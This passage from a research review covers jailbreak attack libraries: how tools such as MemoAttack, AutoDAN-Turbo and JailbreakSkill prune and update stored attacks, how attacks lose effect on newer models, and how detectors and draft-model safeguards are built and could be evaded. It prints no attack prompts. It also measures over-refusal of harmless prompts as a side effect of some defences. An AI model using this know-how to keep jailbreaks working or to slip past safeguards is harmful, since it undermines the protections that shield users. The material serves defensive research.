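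A second rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a given period. Alone, it cut the health-records memory from 1,881 records to 379 under the language model's judgement, and accuracy fell by only about one point. Combining both rules under the strict standard left 248 records and gave the highest accuracy on that task, 42.9%. Rarely used records evidently mattered less here than the pivotal cases in Smyth and Keane's experiment, probably because GPT-4o mini could attempt a task without a close match.

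Xiong and colleagues found that selective addition and deletion scored an average of 10 percentage points higher than storing everything. With both deletion rules in use, the result ranged from 30 points better on health records under the strict standard to 6 points worse on network attacks with a language model as evaluator. Attack libraries rarely have known answers to check against, so the results with a language model as evaluator are probably more relevant to them. Recognising a harmful response may be easier than checking a driving plan, but the error rates of jailbreak judges give little reason for confidence.

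### Pruning skills and attacks

By 2026, many systems had begun to prune the libraries of skills that language model agents use for ordinary work. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a test of one system, AutoRefine, on trip planning. When researchers turned off regular pruning and merging, the library grew to 4.5 times its size, its utilization fell from 0.71 to 0.08, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. In another system, *SkillOps* (2026), success on simulated household tasks was 79.5% with maintenance and 71.9% without it. *SkillOps* uses fixed rules to merge, repair and retire skills, so maintenance requires almost no extra calls to a language model. The survey finds an exception for very short runs, which end before the benefits of maintenance can outweigh the work it takes.

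Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, provide the most direct evidence on attack libraries. Their system, MemoAttack, keeps new entries on probation until they have shown some success. It retires entries whose results decline, brings some of them back if they begin to work again, and eventually removes the rest. To measure what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues switched off one at a time and attacked Qwen3.5 with 150 requests, allowing up to 80 attempts per request:

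| Version of MemoAttack | Attack success rate | Attempts per successful request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No new or modified entries | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| No probation, retirement or removal | 82.0% | 21.2 |
| Entries chosen at random | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No library | 72.0% | 25.4 |

Turning off entry management reduced performance by 11 percentage points, about half of the library's total contribution. The system still had a library but needed almost twice as many attempts per success. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, because the same change also removed probation and the chance for old entries to return.

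Choosing entries at random gave a success rate about 7 points higher than having no library, a difference that could be due to chance, and it saved no attempts. ASTRA's results left open whether an attacker model would do nearly as well with any reasonable entry, but for MemoAttack, at least, most of the library's benefit came from selecting entries well.

The library also became more useful as MemoAttack gained experience. Over a sequence of 400 requests, the average number of attempts fell from 19.7 in the first 50 requests to 10.9 in the last 50. Zhang and colleagues limited the library's size, so once it was full, the system had to replace old entries to add new ones. The limit didn't prevent further improvement, although the experiment had no unlimited library for comparison.

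A deletion rule that acts too quickly can remove useful entries. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the system deletes any skill that goes unused for five consecutive iterations. This may work there because each library serves only one task. In a long-lived attack library, however, an entry that the attacker model needs in 2% of attempts would have about a 90% chance of going unused in any five attempts (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). The rule would soon delete the entry described in the first example, even though its utility was positive.

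Deleting entries after a few failures is also risky. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore protects new skills until the system has enough evidence about them. It notes that a strict size limit undermines this protection, because a full library has to delete its lowest-ranked skills even when there is little evidence about them.

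Another approach is to add cases more selectively. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) applies five quality checks to each new case and removes duplicates, whereas Memento stores every case. Filtering new cases avoids some later deletion, but for an attack library it would again depend on the judge.

Merging similar entries seems safer than deleting them, but the outcome depends on how the system measures similarity. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* merges two skills if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.8. Two attacks with similar descriptions could meet that threshold even if they work on different models. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a system for agents that use websites, more strictly merges skills that reach the same goal only if they behave identically in every context tested, and 14 groups with overlapping goals remained. An attack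 library could likewise treat target models as contexts and merge two entries only if they had the same effect on all of them.

A permanent ban on deleted entries carries a similar risk. *Selm* (2026) moves skills with low utility to a "graveyard" and doesn't allow them back under the same name. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* allows the return of skills retired because the model no longer needed them, but permanently excludes skills that made results worse. Such bans make sense for an agent whose underlying model stays the same, but in an attack library, an entry that one model always refuses may be the only one that works on another. MemoAttack allows retired entries to return, but Zhang and colleagues attacked each target separately, so they didn't measure how often an entry retired on one model would have worked on the next.

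## How libraries lose value as models change

Developers keep replacing their models and training them against known attacks, so a stored attack that works today may fail on the next version. Case-based programs had a similar difficulty when the world changed after they had stored their cases. Leake and Wilson (1999) argued that stored cases are useful only while two assumptions hold, both of which Leake had named in 1996. The first, problem-solution regularity, is that similar problems have similar solutions. The second, problem-distribution regularity, is that new problems resemble the stored ones. They treat both as quantities that a system can measure and that may decline over time.

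### Which condition fails

Wilson's *Case-Base Maintenance* (2001) distinguishes two distances between a new problem and a stored case. The problem distance is the system's measure of how different the new problem is from the stored one, and the system retrieves the case with the smallest problem distance. The real distance is how far the stored solution is from what the new problem needs, measured, for example, by the time it takes to adapt the solution. The real distance is not available to the system when it chooses a case. Ideally, both distances would rank the cases in the same order.

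In an attack library, the real distance could be the number of queries a tester needs before an entry succeeds. Suppose the library files its entries by request, and the developer then updates the model:

| Entry | Problem distance | Queries needed on old model | Queries needed on new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | never succeeds |
| 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 12 | 4 |

The entry closest to the request is the most useful one on the old model. The system still tries it first on the new model, where it is useless, because the request hasn't changed.

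*Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion* (Schack, 2023) lists three ways these regularities can degrade: concept drift, where the same problems come to need different solutions; problem-distribution drift, where different problems come up; and adversarial drift, where an opponent causes the change. Attack libraries are exposed to all three, and the opponent may even own the library, since a developer that collects attacks for training wants them to stop working.

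Which condition fails depends on what has changed:

| Change | Condition that fails | Effect on the library |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model to resist one strategy | similar problems have similar solutions | entries using that strategy fail, and others may keep their value |
| The developer retrains the whole model | similar problems have similar solutions | some entries fail, and the ranking of the rest changes |
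| The developer adds a filter | similar problems have similar solutions | entries fail on the service but might still work on the model alone |
| Users make new kinds of request | new problems resemble stored ones | entries still work, but few suit the new requests |

The second condition can also fail when only the model changes, if the library indexes its entries by the target's response, as AutoDAN-Turbo does. A retrained model may word its refusals differently, so that few stored responses resemble them. A filter may return one fixed message for everything it blocks, so every search returns the same entries. ASTRA searches by request, so neither change affects what it retrieves, but its loss of value is harder to notice because the similarity scores stay high while the entries fail.

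### Published attacks on newer models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, ordered by release date. They wrote 60 harmful questions and applied every method to each, which gave 660 attacks. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was particularly clear within a model family.

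Part of this decline may come from how the team prepared the attacks. When a method needed a model to write or tune its prompts, Huang, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o mini. The tuning therefore suited older models, and some of the methods might do better if a tester ran them directly against a newer one. This makes the results better evidence about old prompts than about the methods that produced them.

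The decline also had exceptions. Smaller models sometimes gave fewer harmful answers than larger ones because they couldn't follow a complicated attack. An entry that fails on a weak model could therefore work on a more capable successor.

Some methods did much worse than their inventors had reported, partly because of how Huang, Zhang and colleagues judged success. They count a response as a success only if it fully answers the original question. Several methods reword the question so heavily that the model answers a different one, and a more lenient judge may accept that answer.

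To compare judges, the team labelled 330 responses from GPT-4o mini by hand, leaving out any that contained a standard refusal phrase. The accuracy figures they publish imply the following counts:

| Judge | Responses counted as successes | Confirmed by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 73 | 73 |
| The judge used in the re-test | 75 | 66 |
| HarmBench's specialised classifier | 116 | 62 |
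| JailbreakRadar's judge | 305 | 72 |
| A judge based on Llama Guard | 0 | 0 |

The success rate for the same responses ranges from 0% to 92% depending on the judge, and is 22% by the human labels. A method first tested with a lenient judge can therefore appear to have lost most of its effect when retested with a stricter one, even if no model has changed.

The decline across models within the re-test doesn't have this problem, since one judge scored every response. However, that judge was trained on responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o mini and tested on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, so its accuracy on the newest models in the comparison is less certain.

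### Training against recorded attacks

Wallace and colleagues collected attacks from the training of OpenAI's GPT-Red and replayed them on GPT versions it had not trained against, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often.

This experiment tested new attacks on old models, the reverse of how a library is normally used. It shows that later models resist the same attacks better, but not how long a stored attack remains useful. GPT-Red also trained mainly on prompt injection, and jailbreaks that target refusals may lose their effect at a different rate.

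Training on such attacks is a likely reason for the improvement. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors to train each production model since GPT-5.2. The model comes across an attack while working on a task, and earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the task. But successive models also differ in many other ways, and the replay doesn't separate the effect of this training from the effects of those other differences.

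Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on a limited set of attacks can learn to resist those patterns while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They therefore trained an attacker model and the defending models together. In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender. A library frozen early in that run would have contained mostly simple attacks, many of which the defender would soon have learned to resist.

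The training also helped against attacks beyond the recorded ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left out of the training one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which the model works on software. Robustness rose above 50% on all of these tests, and the highest result was 89%. An attack in a library can therefore stop working even if the developer has never seen it, so keeping the library secret delays its loss of value but doesn't prevent it.

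### AutoDAN-Turbo in two studies

AutoDAN-Turbo seems to offer a simple measure of decay. In the original study, Liu, Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 88.5% on HarmBench against a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023. When Wen and colleagues ran the method against GPT-5.4 with ten queries per request, it succeeded on 3.0% of HarmBench requests and 6.7% of AdvBench requests. But the tests differed in much more than the target:

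| | Original test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Attempts per request | up to 150 | up to 10 |
| Preparation of the library | 50 separate requests, then five rounds through the 400 test requests | a much shorter run, with two warm-up and three learning iterations |
| Judge | HarmBench's specialised classifier | GPT-4o, counting only the top score of 5 |

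The smaller query budget alone makes a large difference. With 30 queries, the success rates on GPT-5.4 rose to 7.0% on HarmBench and 18.8% on AdvBench. The judge probably matters too, because HarmBench's classifier counted 116 successes where JailMeter's human annotators found 73. The attacker's size may matter less, since the original system still reached 83.8% on GPT-4 Turbo with Gemma-7B as the attacker.

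The later test also included the stage in which AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library, so it measured how well the method works on a new model, not whether entries stored in 2024 still work.

Comparing success rates across studies can be misleading, as results for Anthropic's models show. In the original study, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 1.6% of HarmBench requests to Claude 2.1, using Gemma-7B as the attacker. In the later study, with 30 queries, it succeeded on 51.8% of HarmBench requests to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of this more than 30-fold rise is more plausibly due to differences between the two tests than to Claude becoming easier to attack.

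A safer comparison uses two models from the same study. Wen and colleagues tested five methods on GPT-4.1, released in 2025, and GPT-5.4, released in 2026, with the same judge and budget. These are the results on HarmBench with ten queries:

| Method | What it reuses | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Share of success rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | nothing from earlier requests | 48.3% | 22.0% | 46% |
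| JailbreakSkill, starting skills | 16 stored skills | 89.3% | 26.8% | 30% |
| ReNeLLM | set ways of rewriting and framing a request | 72.5% | 21.3% | 29% |
| TAP | nothing from earlier requests | 64.3% | 10.8% | 17% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | a library it builds itself | 28.8% | 3.0% | 10% |

Every method lost more than half of its success rate. Outdated entries can't explain the whole decline, because PAIR and TAP don't store any, and TAP lost a larger share than the stored skills did. GPT-5.4 is evidently harder to attack in general. To show that a library has aged, a tester would have to find that it loses more than methods without a memory do on the same pair of models. Age can't explain why AutoDAN-Turbo lost the most, because it had built a new library.

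Newer models don't always resist old attacks better. JailbreakSkill's starting skills come from public sources, yet with ten attempts they succeeded on 98.0% of HarmBench requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, a higher rate than on the older GPT-4.1. How quickly a library loses value depends at least as much on the model's developer as on time.

### Prompts, strategies and classes of weakness

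A tester who says that an entry has stopped working can mean one of three things. A prompt has decayed if the exact text no longer succeeds, even after many attempts. A strategy has decayed if new prompts based on the same idea also fail. A class of weakness, such as the tendency to follow instructions planted in a web page, has closed only if attackers can't find any new strategy that exploits it.

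Wallace and colleagues replayed the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues against GPT-5.6, and none of them worked. The automated judge recorded one success, but that was a grading error. At least one strategy, using text that imitates the model's own reasoning, had also lost most of its effect. When Wallace and colleagues tested it with new attacks from GPT-Red, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

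However, the class of weakness remained. When GPT-Red could adapt its attacks in the competition's scenarios, it succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. That rate is low but may be enough for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success.

A model can resist a library's old entries while remaining vulnerable to revised ones. On GPT-5.4, JailbreakSkill's success rate on AdvBench rose from 13.9% to 62.5% after it developed new skills, though it also made more attempts. With only one attempt per request, three of the new skills each succeeded on between 23.6% and 46.5% of new AdvBench requests, while the starting skills had reached only 13.9% with up to ten attempts. The number of attempts can't explain this difference, although the sets of requests were not identical.

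The recovery was weaker on HarmBench, where JailbreakSkill rose 14.2 points, from 26.8% to 41.0%. PAIR gained 10.3 points on the same model just from having 30 queries instead of 10.

How a system repairs its library can help identify what has decayed. If a refined skill works again with the same basic mechanism, the strategy was still sound and only its earlier form had failed. If the system has to invent a different mechanism, the old strategy may have decayed while the class of weakness remained open. The overall rate of 62.5% combines skills that JailbreakSkill refined, merged or invented, so it doesn't show how often each kind of repair worked.

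It is hard to show that a model no longer has a class of weakness. Wilson assumes that a case-based system eventually stores the correct solution to every problem it meets, with outside help if necessary. An attack library has no comparable source of answers. If every entry fails, the model may have become robust, or the library may lack the right attack.

This uncertainty is greatest for the newest models. The studies by Huang, Zhang and colleagues; Wallace and colleagues; Wen and colleagues; and Liu, Li and colleagues did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from Timm and colleagues, who found that none of 1,500 templates worked reliably on the earlier Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested fixed templates on commercial services, so their results can't show whether new prompts based on the same strategies would also fail.

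### Noticing decay in time

A large query budget can hide the early stages of decay. Suppose an entry succeeds on 30% of attempts, and each new version of the model halves that rate. If the attempts are independent and every request is equally difficult, the results are:

| Model version | Success with one attempt | Success with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 97% |
| Second | 15% | 80% |
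| Third | 7.5% | 54% |
| Fourth | 3.75% | 32% |

The second version halves the entry's effect, but a tester who records only whether any of ten attempts succeeded sees the success rate drop by about a sixth. Recording each attempt's outcome would reveal the change sooner.

Wilson describes CBMatrix, a program designed to detect such changes. It recommended ways of storing data for large systems of equations, based on how fast each had been in earlier calculations. When a scientist bought a new computer, some of these recommendations could become outdated. CBMatrix therefore compared the speed predicted from each retrieved case with the actual speed, and recorded results that were unexpectedly fast or slow. One unexpected result might only mean that the computer was busy, so the program waited for a consistent trend before creating a rule to correct each case the next time it was retrieved.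 For example, if the predicted speeds had been about 20% too low, the rule raised them.

Maintainers of an attack library could watch for surprising results in the same way. An entry that used to succeed on 30% of attempts has a 2.8% chance of failing ten times in a row if nothing has changed (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). In a library with hundreds of entries, a few such runs will still occur by chance. But if many entries start failing soon after a model update, the update is the likely cause.

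Correcting entries only when the system retrieves them would also save queries, since the tester wouldn't have to re-test the whole library after every release. But a single correction for all entries, like the one in CBMatrix, would often be wrong, because a new model may block one strategy and leave another untouched, whereas a faster computer speeds up most calculations. Chang and colleagues found that even retraining a model on the same data can change which template works best. The library would therefore need a separate estimate for each entry on each model version, along with the date of the last test.

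If a library ranks entries by past success, updating on retrieval has another drawback: the system rarely retrieves low-rated entries, so it may never discover that a new model is vulnerable to them. JailbreakSkill's ranking partly avoids this by giving extra weight to skills it has seldom tried. After a model update, a tester could also reset the attempt counts so that every old entry gets another chance.

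## Defences built from recorded attacks

Developers can also use recorded attacks to protect models, which offers another test of whether models share weaknesses. If they do, a defence learned from one model's failures should help protect another. But the defence could also succeed without shared weaknesses, because a filter that recognises the wording of well-known jailbreaks will block them in front of any model, including one that would have refused them anyway.

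Failure is also ambiguous, because the two models may fail in different ways or the defence may have learned only the wording of the attacks on A. Testing the defence on reworded attacks against A helps separate these explanations, because a defence that fails there has learned too little even about A. A defence that relies on a second model failing on the same prompts tests more directly whether the models share weaknesses.

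### Small models as an early warning

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built such a defence in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. Before a prompt reaches the large target model, a much smaller draft model writes 20 responses to it. The safety classifier LlamaGuard 2 reads each response together with the prompt and labels the response safe or unsafe. A response counts as a warning if it is labelled unsafe or if the draft model refused. If more than 15% of the responses are warnings (at least four of the 20), the system refuses the request. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the target model and does not check the target's answer.

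To measure transfer, Cai and colleagues ran three automated attack methods against Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium, using 50 harmful requests. They then sent the resulting 30,000 prompts to six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters. Their transfer rate is the share of cases where both the large and the small model gave an unsafe response.

The rate depended heavily on the attack. For GCG, which adds a string of characters found by automated search, it was highest on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, at up to 88%. It was much lower on SmolLM2-135M, which is about the same size. For AutoDAN, a predecessor of AutoDAN-Turbo, the rate peaked at 53% and was mostly below 20%. AutoDAN attacks written for Phi-3-medium hardly transferred.

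The high rates for GCG are weak evidence of a shared weakness. OPT-125M is a pretrained model without refusal training, so it might have answered the same requests just as often without the attack.

For an early warning, the cause of the small model's failure doesn't matter as long as harmless prompts rarely produce the same result. Cai and colleagues found that they almost never did, and argue that even a few unsafe drafts are a strong sign of an attack. With the threshold they chose, however, attacks that transfer weakly often escape. If the 20 responses are independent, the chance of at least four warnings is:

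| Chance that one draft response raises a warning | Chance that the system blocks the prompt |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |

The draft model OPT-125M reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, compared with LlamaGuard reading only the prompt. Compared with LlamaGuard reading the target's finished answer, the average reduction was 17%, but results varied so widely that the draft model evidently did worse in some tests. Its clearest advantage was speed. It detected an AutoDAN attack on Llama-3-70B in less than a second, while detection took 102 seconds when the system had to wait for the target's answer.

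The system wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, about the same as LlamaGuard alone. The true rate may be a little higher, since a separate analysis of the threshold gives 95% accuracy at a setting that should cause fewer false alarms. The harmless prompts were also ordinary questions, few of which would resemble a jailbreak. Even 2% is a lot for a busy service. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks and produce about 20,000 false alarms.

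When an attack works on the target but not on the draft model, the draft responses may all look harmless, and nothing checks what the target then writes. Cai and colleagues describe how an attacker who knows about the defence could find such attacks with an automated search that rewards success on the target and penalises success on the draft model. They argue that differences between the models' vocabularies would make this difficult, but they did not test it. An attacker who writes in ordinary language wouldn't need a common vocabulary and could keep the library entries that work on the target and fail on the draft model. Wen and colleagues' Skill F, for example, worked on GPT-5.4 but never on GLM 5.2.

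### A detector over ten months

A filter that reads only the prompt can work whether or not an attack succeeds against a second model, but it relies on new attacks resembling old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how long this resemblance lasts, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023.

About 900 of the jailbreaks came from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites, which the team relabelled by hand. The other 3,000 rest on simulated choices. Piet and colleagues had 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreak templates, and found 76 templates they could use. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, on the assumption that half of all users are novices and half are experienced. Novices choose a template in proportion to its votes, while experienced users choose in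 proportion to how fast its votes are rising. With three templates, the choices might look like this:

| Template | Votes | New votes per day | Novices | Experienced users | Share of the day's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 100 | 0 | 63% | 0% | 31% |
| Established | 50 | 5 | 31% | 25% | 28% |
| New | 10 | 15 | 6% | 75% | 41% |

The votes are real, but they don't record which jailbreaks people used, so more than three quarters of the attacks in the series depend on this model of user behaviour. Each of the 76 templates appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time.

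Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of the latest prompts as labels. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. Using human labels did not improve the results further.

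Retraining without human labels works only if the detector is good to begin with. When the first training set covered a week instead of a month, the detector caught these shares of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%:

| Retraining | With its own labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |

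The speed of the decline probably depends on the simulated users. If more of them were novices, popular old jailbreaks would stay common for longer, and a fixed detector would lose accuracy more slowly. The decline also differs from the decay of an attack library, because Piet and colleagues count a prompt as a jailbreak whether or not it still works on newer models. Only the mix of prompts changes. In Leake and Wilson's terms, the regularity between past and future problems weakens.

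The retrained detector did poorly on kinds of attack absent from the series, catching only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful responses. A second method, active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. When a prompt has drawn a harmful response, this method extracts the jailbreak, combines it with each of ten other harmful requests and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. The check depends on an attack's effect, so unfamiliar wording matters less. But Piet and colleagues ran it on a small model, Mistral-7B, so an attack that works only on the deployed model could still go undetected.

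### Protection against unseen strategies

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that training a model against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model. The strongest stopped most fixed attacks, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 50% of the time. The paper attributes part of the problem to training examples that cover too few strategies. OpenAI's training on GPT-Red's attacks did carry over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that training on a wide range of attacks can help.

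To widen a defence's coverage, *Rapid Response* (2024) uses a language model to write variants of a few recorded examples of a new attack. The defence then learns from both the examples and the variants. More variants generally lowered the success rate of attacks. But that rate is an average over attacks that resembled the recorded ones and attacks that didn't, so it doesn't separately measure the benefit against unfamiliar strategies.

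Another approach gives the library to the model under attack. In *ARMOR*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare each prompt with a list of known attack strategies, work out what the user is really asking for, and check that request against a safety policy. During training they randomly removed irrelevant strategies from the list so that the model would learn to consult it instead of memorising it. Advanced automated attacks, including AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 6% of the time against this model, compared with more than 40% against other models that reason about safety before answering.

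Zhao and colleagues also report that the success rate of strategies left out of training fell to zero when they added those strategies to the list while the model was in use. The result shows that a defender can respond to a newly recorded strategy without retraining the model, which is valuable when new attacks appear every week. It provides less evidence about strategies that nobody has recorded.

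### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can resist a library of recorded attacks by refusing anything that looks like one of them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that safety training can cause this because harmful training examples also contain harmless features, such as a phrase or a fictional setting, which the model learns to associate with refusal. Adding ordinary harmless examples to the training data can improve some measures but still leave the model refusing many harmless requests that resemble the harmful examples.

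*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how often a model with eight billion parameters refused harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The model refused in 17.5% of attempts, and it refused 9% of the prompts in all four attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, only about 0.1% would be refused all four times (0.175⁴ ≈ 0.001). The refusals were therefore concentrated mainly in a minority of prompts, and users who send such prompts would gain little by trying again.

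Ordinary tests can miss a defence's tendency to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences, one that reminds the model to behave safely and one that adds text optimised against attacks. Both caused refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming problems. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. The paper's own method, which combines signals from the prompt and the response, raised it by 3.4 points, from 12.2% to 15.6%.

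A defence that blocks every attack in a library should also be tested on harmless prompts with the same wording and structure. A system that does nothing is trivially safe, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading security scores alongside measures of capability.

### Old attacks as a regression test

In software engineering, a regression test checks that a new version hasn't brought back an old fault. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies this to language models by proposing a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which the developer reruns whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it uses change. An attack library can supply cases for this set if its entries are fixed prompts or templates, so that every version gets the same test.

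A failed regression test shows that a known attack works on the new version. Such failures can appear even when the developer hasn't deliberately changed the safeguards, since Chang and colleagues found that retraining on the same data can change which jailbreaks work. Each attack needs to be tried several times, or the developer may mistake a chance refusal for a repaired weakness.

Passing a test built from the library is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose a model is vulnerable to 100 strategies and the library contains 40 of them. If the developer trains the model to resist only those 40, the share of library strategies that work falls from 100% to zero, but the other 60 still work. The test can't detect them because it contains only attacks that somebody has already found.

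Timm and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own standard, which combines 67 known techniques into fixed attacks. They regard failure as proof that a model lacks the best available safeguards, but say a model that passes may still be insecure. Even with a fixed set of attacks, a single total can be misleading. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-designed attacks that worked reliably fell from ten to zero for biological weapons, but stayed similar or rose in the other four fields.

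*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed techniques, such as encoding the request or splitting it up, produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5, covering at most about 1% and 0.2% of the requests. Tree search, which adapts to the model's responses, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0%. A regression test with only the fixed techniques would have missed most of the failures.

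Franco also tested a later release, Fable 5.1:

| Requests and attack | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety requests, tree search | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| All requests, tree search | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| All requests, one persuasive rewrite | 0.4% | 7.6% |

If Anthropic had tested Fable 5.1 only for the most serious weakness found in Fable 5, the new model would have looked safer, even though persuasion attacks succeeded much more often against it. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. But that doesn't easily explain why the success rate rose so much more for persuasion than for tree search, or why child-safety attacks became less successful. Fable 5.1 also answered more of the prompts, but among answered prompts, the success rate of persuasion still rose from 0.7% to 9.5%.

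### Publishing a library

Researchers need recorded attacks to reproduce results and build defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this case for a public benchmark that archives jailbreak prompts, so that others can compare methods on the same prompts. Piet and colleagues released their whole dataset, arguing that the techniques were already public and that documenting them would improve defences enough to outweigh the risk.

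Attacks that transfer between models add to that risk. A developer can patch its own model against a published attack, but the attack may still work on another company's model, or on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who fail against one model can look for a weaker one. They estimate that finding a broadly effective jailbreak with their tools costs about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with a published library could avoid that expense.

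Many researchers therefore publish only part of what they have:

| Source | What it publishes | What it withholds or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | jailbreaks, harmless prompts and code | nothing comparable |
| Timm and colleagues | results and general descriptions of techniques | full details, available on request to governments, developers and established researchers |
| Maple and colleagues | methods and overall results | prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, open only to approved reviewers |
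| Franco | success rates and the openings of some harmful answers | the harmful instructions in those answers |

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) uses only public prompts and publishes no harmful answers, but acknowledges that its tables of overall results could still point attackers to the weakest models. It includes the tables because people choosing a model need the same information.

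Withholding exact prompts gives less protection against skilled attackers than against novices. Timm and colleagues expect widely shared prompts to lose their effect as developers patch models against them, and they write new versions using techniques from public sources. A skilled attacker can also write new versions from a general description. Withholding the prompts also stops developers from training directly on the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks are varied, correctly judged or still effective.

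The case for open publication is strongest for old prompts that no longer work on models in use. For attacks that still work, telling developers first and then giving approved researchers access keeps most of the defensive value of publication. Timm and colleagues sent companies the full version of their study before releasing a redacted one. When an attack transfers between models, the warning has to reach every developer whose models may be vulnerable, including those whose models the researchers never tested.
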